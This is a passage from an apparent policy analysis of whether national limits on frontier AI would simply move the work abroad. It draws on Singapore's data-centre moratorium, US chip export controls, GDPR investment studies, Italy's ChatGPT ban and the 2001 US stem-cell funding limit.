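Where the miners went is more encouraging for those who fear that displaced AI work will go wherever the rules are weakest. Kazakhstan was cheap and close to China, but power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes soon drove miners away. Russia had plenty of energy, yet its computing power fell from 13.6 to 8.7 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that miners feared political risk, since Russia's central bank was lobbying for a ban. Most of the growth was in the United States. Owners of expensive machines seem to value stable government,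 and AI data centres cost far more than mining sites.

### Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity in 2021, according to *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The government had reviewed the industry in 2019 because of its growing energy use and emissions, and stopped new construction, though existing data centres continued to operate. It passed no law and at first made no announcement. According to an article on BeBeez, companies realised there was a moratorium when they could no longer get permits, and government agencies acknowledged it only in late 2020.

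Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had 10 MW of data-centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to W.Media's *Johor*. By January 2025 it had 397 MW in operation, compared with 1,072 MW in Singapore, according to *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) by the market-data firm DC Byte. DC Byte's later report, *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), gives 487 MW for Johor in July 2025.

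Newspapers often quote much larger figures, which include unbuilt projects. Johor's total in July 2025 was 5,775 MW, but 60 per cent of that was at an early stage, which by DC Byte's definition means the projects had not secured everything they needed. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts the planned total in July 2026 at 7,000 MW, about eight times the existing level, which implies somewhat less than 900 MW in operation.

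Khaleej Times calls Johor the "overwhelming, $35 billion beneficiary" of the moratorium. The timing fits, but it is less clear how much of the growth the moratorium caused, because nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without it. If Singapore would have built 300 MW, Johor's growth of 387 MW up to January 2025 would give a leakage rate of 1.3. That is hard to believe as a measure of displacement alone, so some of those data centres must have been built in Johor for other reasons.

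Johor's boom had plenty of causes besides Singapore's restrictions. Johor has cheap land and, at least initially, had spare electricity. The *APPD Market Report Article* (2025) from JLL, a property consultancy, also mentions lower costs and government support. Demand for cloud computing and AI was growing throughout the region, and Singapore was running short of land and power regardless of government policy. Malaysia and Singapore have since created a special economic zone where companies can pay 5 per cent corporate tax for 15 years, but Johor was already booming by then.

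The growth also continued after the moratorium ended in 2022, but Singapore was still restricting construction, so this doesn't show that the moratorium was unimportant. Singapore replaced the moratorium with competitions for small amounts of capacity. Four operators won a total of 80 MW in 2023, and four won 200 MW in August 2026 (The Straits Times, *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*). The second award attracted more than 20 applications (The Business Times, *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*). Fitch, a credit-rating agency, expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor (analysis reproduced in Business Today, *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, 2026).

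Singapore used the competitions to demand cleaner data centres. Applicants for the latest round had to obtain at least half their power from approved green sources. Each site's total power use, including cooling and other overheads, could be no more than 1.25 times that of its computers, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. The government reduced local harm and still attracted investment, but it could not set the same standards for the much larger number of data centres across the strait.

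The computing that moved is probably the kind most relevant to AI. DC Byte expects Singapore to keep computing for banks, network connections and other services that need a fast response, while energy-intensive training clusters may go to neighbouring countries. Training, unlike a chatbot, doesn't need to respond quickly, so it can run almost anywhere with enough power. Many of the companies work on both sides of the border, so the restriction on sites moved their buildings without changing who controlled the computing. Singtel, for example, is developing a campus in Johor with Telekom Malaysia that could grow to 200 MW.

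Johor has since become more selective. Its residents held Malaysia's first public protest against a data centre in February 2026, complaining about dust and water. The state had already stopped approving the most water-intensive designs, and it rejected up to 30 per cent of new applications in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. That report attributes the rejections mainly to poor planning and slow construction of grid connections. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output* reports that operators of Johor's 19 data centres asked for 73 million litres of water a day and received approval for 21 million.

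Tighter rules in Johor have not made it harder to build data centres for AI in particular. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in early 2026 that Malaysia had been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. Malaysia has limited electricity and was giving priority to AI. Some investors are looking at other countries, and the article in Khaleej Times quotes an analyst at the property firm Savills who sees more interest in Thailand. Displaced work can move again when the first neighbouring country runs out of capacity, though each move takes time.

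### American moratoria and the export clause

A moratorium in a single American state or county would probably displace computing more easily than Singapore's. A developer could move to the next county and keep the same currency, lawyers and chip supplier, under the same federal law. States have already competed for Bitcoin mining. At the end of 2021 Georgia had 31 per cent of the country's mining and Texas and Kentucky had 11 per cent each. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap electricity, available sites and favourable laws as reasons. Kentucky offered tax breaks, and de Vries and colleagues estimate that its mining then produced more carbon emissions than any other state's.

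Local opposition may delay more projects than it moves. Khaleej Times reports that JLL estimates 57 per cent of data-centre projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, and lists residents' objections among the causes, along with grid connections and equipment. Moving a data centre from one state to another does almost nothing to reduce risks from frontier AI, since w stays at 1. A delay helps only if the developer cannot use other computing power in the meantime.

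A federal moratorium, such as the one in the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would remove the option of moving to another state. With a moratorium alone, American developers could still build in Canada or Finland, and Nvidia could sell the chips that American sites no longer needed to any buyer its existing licences allowed. The bill would limit both by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without safeguards.

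The export clause would reduce leakage in two ways. Countries without safeguards could no longer buy the chips that Americans gave up, and they would also lose chips they could have bought without the bill. For those countries, the leakage rate through hardware might even be negative. Countries with safeguards could still buy chips, probably at lower prices, so some computing would still move abroad. But the clause could direct it to places that supervise it, where w would be lower if the safeguards were effective.

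Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, and a chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The bill would miss such shipments if it covered only goods leaving American ports. Existing export controls deal with this through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The bill would need a similar rule. Someone would also have to decide which countries' safeguards were adequate, and allies that hosted American data centres would push for a lenient standard.

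The clause would not recall chips already abroad or affect those China makes itself. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, makes the same charge of unilateral disarmament as Leahy and Alfour do, and says the bill would let other countries overtake America's leading companies. That claim is too broad, because countries that depend on American-designed chips would lose supplies too. It is stronger for China, because American controls already deny Chinese companies the best chips. The new clause would take little more from them, while American construction would stop completely.

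### Chip controls as a restriction aimed at others

Export controls on chips are possible because so few companies can make them. Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print the circuits, and on American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research for other equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the memory. A government that can influence all these companies can largely decide who builds frontier-scale data centres.

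The United States began to use this position in October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, a later update changed the performance limits, and further rules covered more manufacturing tools and many more Chinese companies. Japan and the Netherlands had to cooperate, which the essay says they did unwillingly. In April 2025 the US government also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules and that is useful mainly for running models. It relaxed that decision within months.

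These controls are unilateral, but unlike a ban, they let American developers carry on as before and are meant to reduce only foreign work. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, says one might regard them as a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, the economist Joan Robinson's term for a measure that benefits one country at the expense of the rest, and argues that such policies are a poor way to build trust. A country that stopped its own training while controlling chips would have a better claim to be acting for safety, though the Chinese government might not agree.

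The effect on China is hard to measure. The strongest evidence that the controls failed is the quality of Chinese models. The Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released in late 2024 and early 2025, as proof that Chinese companies could develop advanced models despite the restrictions. In June 2026, Zhipu had a model good enough to offer to Anthropic's customers. These examples show that the controls did not stop Chinese development, but not how much more Chinese companies would have achieved with as many chips as they wanted. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had access to "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". He has an interest in the controls, which Anthropic supports, but his point is reasonable because a company short of chips has to choose between training new models, running experiments and serving customers.

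A good model is weak evidence of how many chips its developer has. A better test would compare China's total AI computing power with what it would have bought if sales had been unrestricted, though the latter can only be estimated. China's actual total is also uncertain because smuggled chips do not appear in reported sales. Smuggled batches of a few thousand chips matter to a small laboratory but would not replace open purchases by a country's largest companies.

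Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. ByteDance has a data centre in Johor, and Tencent and Alibaba have invested there. The Malaysian company YTL planned a supercomputer in the state with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are too powerful to sell legally to China. A control on exports to China does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting such a machine over the internet. The Biden administration tried to close this gap with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which, according to an essay in The Cairo Review, aimed to keep restricted hardware from Chinese firms anywhere in the world. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. A commercial developer could still train a chatbot on a foreign cloud even if, as the essay suggests, Chinese companies linked to the military are unlikely ever to trust one with sensitive data.

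Singapore's moratorium and the American chip controls both increased demand for data centres in Johor. The moratorium displaced demand from Singapore, the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to look for computing outside China, and Johor had the land and power to serve both.

The controls have probably also helped Chinese chipmakers. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or go without, so Huawei gains customers even if its chips are worse, and can use their money and experience to improve the next generation. The Cairo Review describes Huawei as trying to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. It also puts the cost of the disruption to American and allied firms at hundreds of billions of dollars that could have paid for research, but does not show how it reached that figure.

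The controls caused only part of this. China made AI a national priority in 2015 and published a plan in 2017 to build up its own capacity, as Aaronson recounts, and it was using subsidies and state investment years before October 2022. The controls made that effort more urgent and guaranteed it customers. The controls may also hurt Chinese companies less over time, as domestic chips improve and give them an alternative. The longer a ban that relied on the controls lasted, the more a Chinese chip industry could undermine it.

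### Who would get the chips that a training ban freed

If the United States banned frontier training, American companies would need fewer new chips. How much demand fell would depend on how many chips they still wanted for running existing models. Suppose they bought 100 fewer a day. Manufacturers would lower their prices, foreign buyers would take some of those 100 chips, and factories would not make the rest.

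Economists describe this with two responses to price. Let a be the number of chips by which production falls for each 1 per cent drop in price, and b the number of extra chips that foreigners buy. The price falls until the two together account for the missing American purchases, so the leakage rate for chips is

L = b/(a + b).

Export controls work by making b smaller. The numbers in the table are invented to show the mechanism. In it, a is 2. Without controls, b is 6, of which China accounts for 3 and countries with adequate safeguards for only 1.

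| Who may buy | b | Fall in price | Extra chips bought abroad | Chips not made | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any country | 6 | 12.5% | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Any country except China | 3 | 20% | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only countries with safeguards | 1 | 33% | 33 | 67 | 0.33 |

Excluding China removes half of the foreign response but reduces leakage only from 75 chips to 60, because the price falls further and other buyers buy more. A control on one buyer mostly changes where the chips go, which may be enough for people who mainly want to keep them from China. The clause in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is more useful for people worried about dangerous AI in any country, because it applies to every country without safeguards.

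Without controls, China would probably be the largest new customer, because its companies already want more of these chips than they can get. With controls on China alone, the most likely buyers are governments and companies that have money and want to catch up. Aaronson lists a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion in AI and a European one for 200 billion euros. Data centres in places like Johor could also take chips, if they had the electricity. Chinese developers could then rent some of those chips, which in the example would push b back up towards 6.

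The first months of a ban would be the most difficult. Factories plan production well ahead and cannot cut it quickly, so for any chips that American companies did not want, *a* would be close to zero and *L* close to 1. China's miners relocated their machines under similar conditions, when there were 2.9 million devices in the world and no quick way to reduce the number. To avoid this, a government could let American companies keep buying chips to run existing models, or buy the surplus itself and store it. Stored chips would add to a compute overhang when the ban ended. Selling them abroad would avoid an overhang at home but give foreign developers the computing power immediately.

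## How restrictions change investment and where companies locate

Data centres and training runs need funding up front, and a restriction can make investors less willing to provide it. Expected revenue falls if the company can no longer build or sell what it planned, and costs rise if it has to hire lawyers, test its products and keep records. Investors who don't know what the law will allow may also wait.

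For frontier developers, compliance is probably the least important of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that a company like OpenAI might spend $25 million on the safety tests that a law could require, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. On those rough figures, testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost of training. A ban affects revenue instead, because the developer could not legally sell the forbidden model however much it spent on compliance.

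Uncertainty about future rules can delay investment even when a project looks profitable. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will return $130 million if the rules turn out lenient or $80 million if they turn out strict, with an even chance of each. An investor who has to decide today would go ahead, because the average return is $105 million. An investor who can wait a year to learn the rules will invest only if they are lenient. Waiting gives an even chance of gaining $30 million, which is worth about $13.6 million today at 10 per cent interest, compared with $5 million from investing immediately. The investor therefore waits, even though no rule has taken effect and the strict version may never be adopted.

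Something similar seems to have happened in biotechnology in late 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026), American and Chinese proposals for new restrictions stalled a boom in deals. One American investor, Samsara BioCapital, had been negotiating with a Chinese company for months when the U.S. Treasury made its proposal.

Money that leaves a restricted industry can finance the same work in another country, move into another field, or go uninvested because companies keep the cash, return it to shareholders or never raise it. Only the first of these is displacement. If investors withdraw $100 million from American AI companies, put $20 million into foreign ones, spend $50 million on railways and keep the rest, the leakage rate for investment (the share that moves to the same work abroad) is 0.2. American AI companies have still lost the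 full $100 million, and opponents of the ban would quote that figure.

### Venture deals after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how digital regulation affects investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies can collect and use personal data, gives people the right to see and delete what a company holds on them, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue.

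*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) counts venture capital deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies, in 24 European countries and in the US states from July 2017 to September 2018. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Europe after GDPR took effect in May 2018 and subtracts the change in the United States over the same months. The American figures stand in for what would have happened in Europe without the law, so the method works only if the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel.

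Relative to American ventures, European ones closed 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and raised 39.6 per cent less in an average deal. The effects were especially clear for companies less than three years old.

The researchers later extended the data to January 2014 to April 2019 and estimated a larger fall in the monthly number of deals, 26.1 per cent. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, reports a fall of about 31 per cent for companies that depend heavily on data. It also says the effects were largest in the first six months, as one would expect if some investors were waiting to see how regulators would behave, but some effects lasted into the next six months.

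*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found much smaller effects on investment between 2016 and 2018, when investors knew the law was coming, than after enforcement began. It suggests that investors understood the costs only when Apple, Google and other platforms revealed how they would comply, around the time enforcement began. A ban on AI development might affect investment sooner, because its main effect on revenue would be obvious as soon as a legislature passed it.

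These results measure changes in European investment relative to the United States, not absolute changes. ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, reported that venture capital invested in European technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent" since the law took effect. It seems to have combined the relative falls in the number of deals and in their size, since 0.824 × 0.604 is just under 0.5. European investment could have fallen by much less than half, or even risen, while American investment grew faster.

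A relative decline also cannot show whether money moved abroad. The table gives three invented cases that all produce a relative decline of about 26 per cent. Each starts with 100 deals in Europe and 200 in the United States.

| What happens | European deals afterwards | American deals afterwards | Change relative to the US | Change in the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors abandon some European deals and do nothing else | 74 | 200 | −26% | −26 |
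| Every lost European deal moves to the United States | 81 | 219 | −26% | 0 |
| Both markets grow, but Europe grows more slowly | 111 | 300 | −26% | +111 |

The study could produce the same headline number if Europe lost deals and none moved to the United States (a leakage rate of 0), or if Europe lost fewer deals and all of them moved there (a leakage rate of 1). Each deal that moves counts twice, once as a European loss and again as an American gain, so the method exaggerates Europe's loss.

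Comparing Europe with countries other than the United States helps to show whether the lost deals moved there. If all of them had gone to the United States, European deals would have fallen by only 19 per cent relative to a region that received none of them. INFORMS says that comparisons with the United States and with the rest of the world gave similar results, with a fall of about 31 per cent in both for data-related ventures. This is evidence against a large diversion to the United States in particular, though investors could have spread the money across the world.

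Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that after enforcement of the GDPR began, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent relative to the American market. The estimated fall for deals led by Europeans was 12.98 per cent, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to take a minor role in European deals and let a local partner lead. This pattern makes sense if the main problem was uncertainty, because an investor in Berlin can find out what a German regulator will tolerate more easily than one in California can.

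The same paper comes closest to direct evidence of displacement. Deals funded only by Americans became more common in the United States and less common in Europe. American investors may have moved money home, but this is only a pattern on a chart, and American venture capital might have grown anyway. Deals funded only by Europeans became less common in both places, so European investors don't seem to have moved their money to the United States.

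These studies also don't show how many companies moved. Jia and his co-authors warn that promising European start-ups may relocate in search of finance, but that is a prediction. Companies also had little to gain by moving to escape the GDPR, because it applies to companies anywhere that serve people in the EU. A ban on development would depend on where the developer works rather than where its customers live, so a start-up could gain more by leaving. The GDPR estimates may therefore understate how much a ban would cause companies to relocate. They do suggest that a country reliant on foreign investors could lose investment quickly even if its own investors stayed.

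### Apps that disappeared

GDPR may also have eliminated products without moving them elsewhere. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a market model, they estimated that the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

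A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the estimates of these effects are probably too large, because the study has no control group and omits an important variable. A simple comparison of the store before and after May 2018 attributes every change at that time to the law, including any changes Google made itself. Jia and his co-authors could at least subtract what was happening in the United States.

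Some of the missing apps may also have been no great loss. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that the law made European apps less intrusive, since developers had to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. The law was meant to discourage apps that could make money only without asking. Similarly, a fall in investment after an AI ban would include the investment that the ban was supposed to stop, so not all of the fall would be unintended.

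### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is the closest example of a government cutting off a leading AI product. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses after the country's data-protection authority found that it broke privacy law. The service returned on 28 April, with age checks and a way for people to object to OpenAI using their data for training. The order restricted the use of ChatGPT in Italy, but OpenAI's developers, chips and investors were elsewhere, so there was no development to displace.

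Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50 per cent less likely to release finished software in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but then recovered.

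A later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of over 36,000 programmers and a wider range of measures. It confirmed the fall in releases, but found that less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce some output in those two days. More experienced programmers showed no systematic change in total output, though there were signs that they fixed fewer problems. The researchers suspect that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to correct, or simply distracted them. Modern models write much better code, so losing access to one now would probably do more harm to programmers' productivity.

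Many Italians went around the ban. Italian searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale of interest on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Searches are weaker evidence than actual use, which the researchers could not observe directly, but both measures suggest that people looked for ways to reach ChatGPT. Google's competing chatbot, Bard, was not yet available in Europe, so switching to it would have been no easier than getting around the ban.

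Users could easily avoid a ban on ChatGPT by connecting through another country because it was still running there. A ban on training models is harder to avoid, since a company would need tens of thousands of chips abroad.

The ban also affected Italian share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated each company's exposure to ChatGPT, meaning how much of its work ChatGPT could do or assist. They compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that the more exposed Italian companies underperformed the less exposed ones by about 9 per cent during the ban. Small and new companies were affected most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9 per cent is a difference between companies, not an estimate of the loss to the Italian economy.

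It is surprising that a company could lose 9 per cent of its value over a month without a chatbot, since share prices should reflect many years of profits and investors widely expected OpenAI to restore the service. Bertomeu and his co-authors also found no notable recovery in the two months after it returned. They suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in the future of AI in Italy, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. If that is right, most of the loss came from uncertainty about later rules. But the lack of a recovery could also mean that something other than the ban had pushed these shares down. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, who issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban.

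### The AI Act and Europe's share of investment

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, restricts much less than a ban on frontier development would. It prohibits social scoring, systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, databases of faces scraped from the internet, and most software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. Few investors were counting on revenue from these products. The more expensive provisions cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Companies that make these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

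Europe attracts far less AI investment than the United States, as critics of the AI Act point out, but the gap in venture capital is older than the Act. Jia and his co-authors report that annual venture investment in the EU averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7 per cent in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. Between 2014 and 2019, before the Act existed, 34 per cent of European deals in their sample went to companies that depended on data, compared with 49 per cent of American deals.

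Europe's shortage of large funds probably explains a good part of the gap in AI, because frontier companies need to raise billions. A promising European laboratory may have to look for American investors however AI is regulated. Regulation in general could still be a cause, since more than half of small and medium-sized European companies name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge. That complaint also covers tax, employment and product rules, though, and most of those companies don't work in AI.

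No study seems to have isolated the AI Act's effect on investment in the way Jia and his co-authors tried to do for GDPR. Comparing European and American totals for 2025 and 2026 would make this difficult, because a few enormous American funding rounds could widen the gap even if nothing had changed in Europe. The EU's plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI could also offset any investment the Act deters, so even an increase in European investment would not show that the Act was harmless.

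In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. This lowered companies' costs for the time being, but it also gave investors a new reason to wonder whether the rules would change again before they took effect. The delay might make a better study possible, because a researcher could compare European companies that make high-risk software, such as recruitment tools, with European companies whose products the duties do not cover. If the duties were deterring investors, investment should have risen more in the first group after the delay. Studying only European companies would avoid a comparison with the American boom, but researchers would still learn little about frontier models, which fall under separate duties in the Act.

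### How much revenue would go to Chinese developers

In the United States, people worry more that existing developers will lose customers to China than that start-ups will fail to find investors. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits companies' computing power or their use of AI to do AI research. In the other, companies keep developing models but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk concludes that American developers would lose revenue in both cases, but that it "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs".

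There are good reasons to agree. Customers could keep using current American models, so much of the lost revenue would be the extra money they would have paid for something better. Chinese models are also cheaper, so a customer who does switch takes less revenue to China than the American company loses. If s is the share of the lost business that switches to Chinese models, and p is their price relative to American ones, the revenue diverted to China is

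s × p × the revenue lost.

As long as Chinese models are cheaper, Chinese companies will gain less in sales than American developers lose. For example, if a hypothetical American developer loses $100 million in sales and half of that business goes to Chinese models that cost a fifth as much, Chinese companies gain $10 million.

Some customers have already switched to Chinese models. OpenRouter gives programmers access to models from many companies. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of its six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese, largely because they were cheap. By July, seven of the top ten were Chinese, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter article that calls this "a price story, not a capability story". If so, the customers who care most about price have less reason to wait for a slowdown before switching, and those still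 paying for the best American models would be harder to win over. But OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they probably switch more readily than a bank that has built its software around one supplier.

The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, because they show that Chinese models are good enough for a great deal of work. Customers who pay for quality might switch once a Chinese model matched the best American one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, while Asia Society estimates two to three. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, American companies might lose few customers from a three-month delay by ChinaTalk's estimate, but many by Asia Society's.

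Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) considers what might happen after a financial crash. If Western companies retreated to government contracts and customers who pay premium prices, Chinese companies could win much of the rest of the world, especially developing countries, with cheaper models. A crash would leave Western companies short of money for everything, whereas in a deliberate slowdown they could keep cutting prices and looking for customers abroad. A permanent ban on new frontier models would be closer to the Chatham House scenario, because American products would become less attractive every year.

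More revenue would also not directly increase Chinese development, because companies already short of chips might have to divert some from training to serve the new customers. The money would matter more if they could use it to buy more chips.

### What investors' reactions to the 2026 pauses can show

There is little evidence so far of what the 2026 pauses cost the companies that paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gives no total, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Still, Anthropic has since proposed legal speed limits for the whole industry, which would at least stop its American rivals from taking the customers it gives up.

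Share prices are hard to interpret, even though they look like a more objective measure. Zhipu's shares jumped after Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, but Zhipu had announced a new model at almost the same time. Some of the rise may have come from investors expecting Anthropic's customers to switch, and we can't tell from the share price how much may instead have come from enthusiasm for the new model, which might have raised the price even without the suspension.

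The effect of a voluntary pause is even harder to infer from share prices, because the announcement contains good news as well as bad. Selling its next model later than planned should lower the company's value, but telling investors that the model is powerful enough to be worth pausing for might raise it. If the share price didn't move, the pause might have cost the company nothing, or the two effects might have cancelled out. Companies also often announce a pause after a safety incident, so investors may be reacting to the prospect of lawsuits.

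The main evidence of how investors react when a privately held developer pauses is the valuation at its next funding round. Investors negotiate that valuation over weeks or months, so it also reflects revenue growth and competitors' new models. A higher valuation after a pause would show that the pause had not deterred investors, but the company might have been worth still more without it. Bertomeu and his co-authors could compare hundreds of companies with different exposure to the same ban, and even their result has more than one possible explanation. No such comparison is possible for frontier developers, because there are only a handful and each pauses at a different time and for a different reason.

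## How research moves and changes when one country limits it

Researchers can respond to a restriction in more ways than investors can. They may stop the forbidden work, take it abroad, or switch to related work that is still legal at home. Foreign groups may also expand to fill the gap without hiring anyone from the restricting country.

Only moves abroad and foreign expansion add to the leakage rate. Suppose a limit ends the work of 100 research groups, of which 60 change subject, 30 close and 10 move abroad, while foreign universities set up 15 new groups in response. The leakage rate is 0.25. The groups that changed subject still matter if their new subject is also dangerous.

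### What the United States limited in 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Scientists had to destroy an embryo to start each new line of cells, which would then keep dividing in the laboratory. Congress had banned federal funding for such work in 1995, so Thomson used money from the company Geron.

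In August 2001 President Bush decided that federal money could support research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines but not on newer ones. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund work on any line (Furman, Murray and Stern 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*), so the decision was not a ban. It also allowed the first federal grants in the field, though scientists had hoped for more generous terms. Levine (2007) counts 21 eligible lines, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones, which made them less useful for treating patients.

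Laboratories had to keep work on newer embryonic stem cell lines physically separate from anything federal money paid for. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources away from other research. President Obama lifted the federal funding limit in March 2009.

### How far American stem-cell research fell behind

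Furman and colleagues compared stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, but politicians did not restrict RNA interference. They took 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for American and foreign authors.

As an invented example, suppose that before the limit, American scientists publish as many papers as foreign scientists on both stem cells and RNA interference. After it, they publish 60 stem-cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, and 90 papers on RNA interference for every 100. The American share was falling somewhat anyway, so the estimate compares 60 with 90 rather than with 100. The ratio is two-thirds, so the estimated effect of the limit is a fall of a third.

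By this method, American stem-cell output was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The August decision cannot explain much of the fall in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Scientists' uncertainty about what the new president would allow may have caused some of it. As with the GDPR estimates, any foreign growth that the limit caused would make the estimate overstate the American loss.

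Richer universities recovered first. The top 25 were nearly back to normal after 2003, while other American institutions had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006.

Foreign collaborators also helped Americans keep working in the field. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most, while the number written with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. An American could leave part of a project to a partner in a country with looser rules, so some research went abroad without any researcher moving.

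Other studies find no overall decline in the American contribution. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the American contribution had not diminished.

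These results conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early setback would hardly affect a total that runs to 2010. The results also depend on how the field is defined. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that American performance seems to decline if one counts papers that cite Thomson's, but not if one counts papers that report deriving or using the cells.

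Moon and Cho then looked separately at deriving new stem cell lines, the work the limit was aimed at. The American share of this work fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 per cent in 2002–2005, while the shares of China, South Korea and the United Kingdom all rose. Over the same years, the American share of research on how stem cells turn into other cells rose from 25 to 31.6 per cent. American scientists seem to have shifted within the field, away from work that federal money could not support. But the numbers are small. The percentages for deriving lines appear to be 2 out of 8 and then 5 out of 36. If so, Americans did more of this work than before, but their output grew more slowly than that of other countries combined.

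Laboratories could also switch to stem cells from animals or adults, which the limit did not affect. Furman and colleagues thought switching was so easy that they decided against using research on those cells as their main comparison. A large switch should have raised the American share of that research, but the share began to fall in 2003. Either few scientists switched or growth in foreign research hid the effect.

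### Where the scientists and the money went

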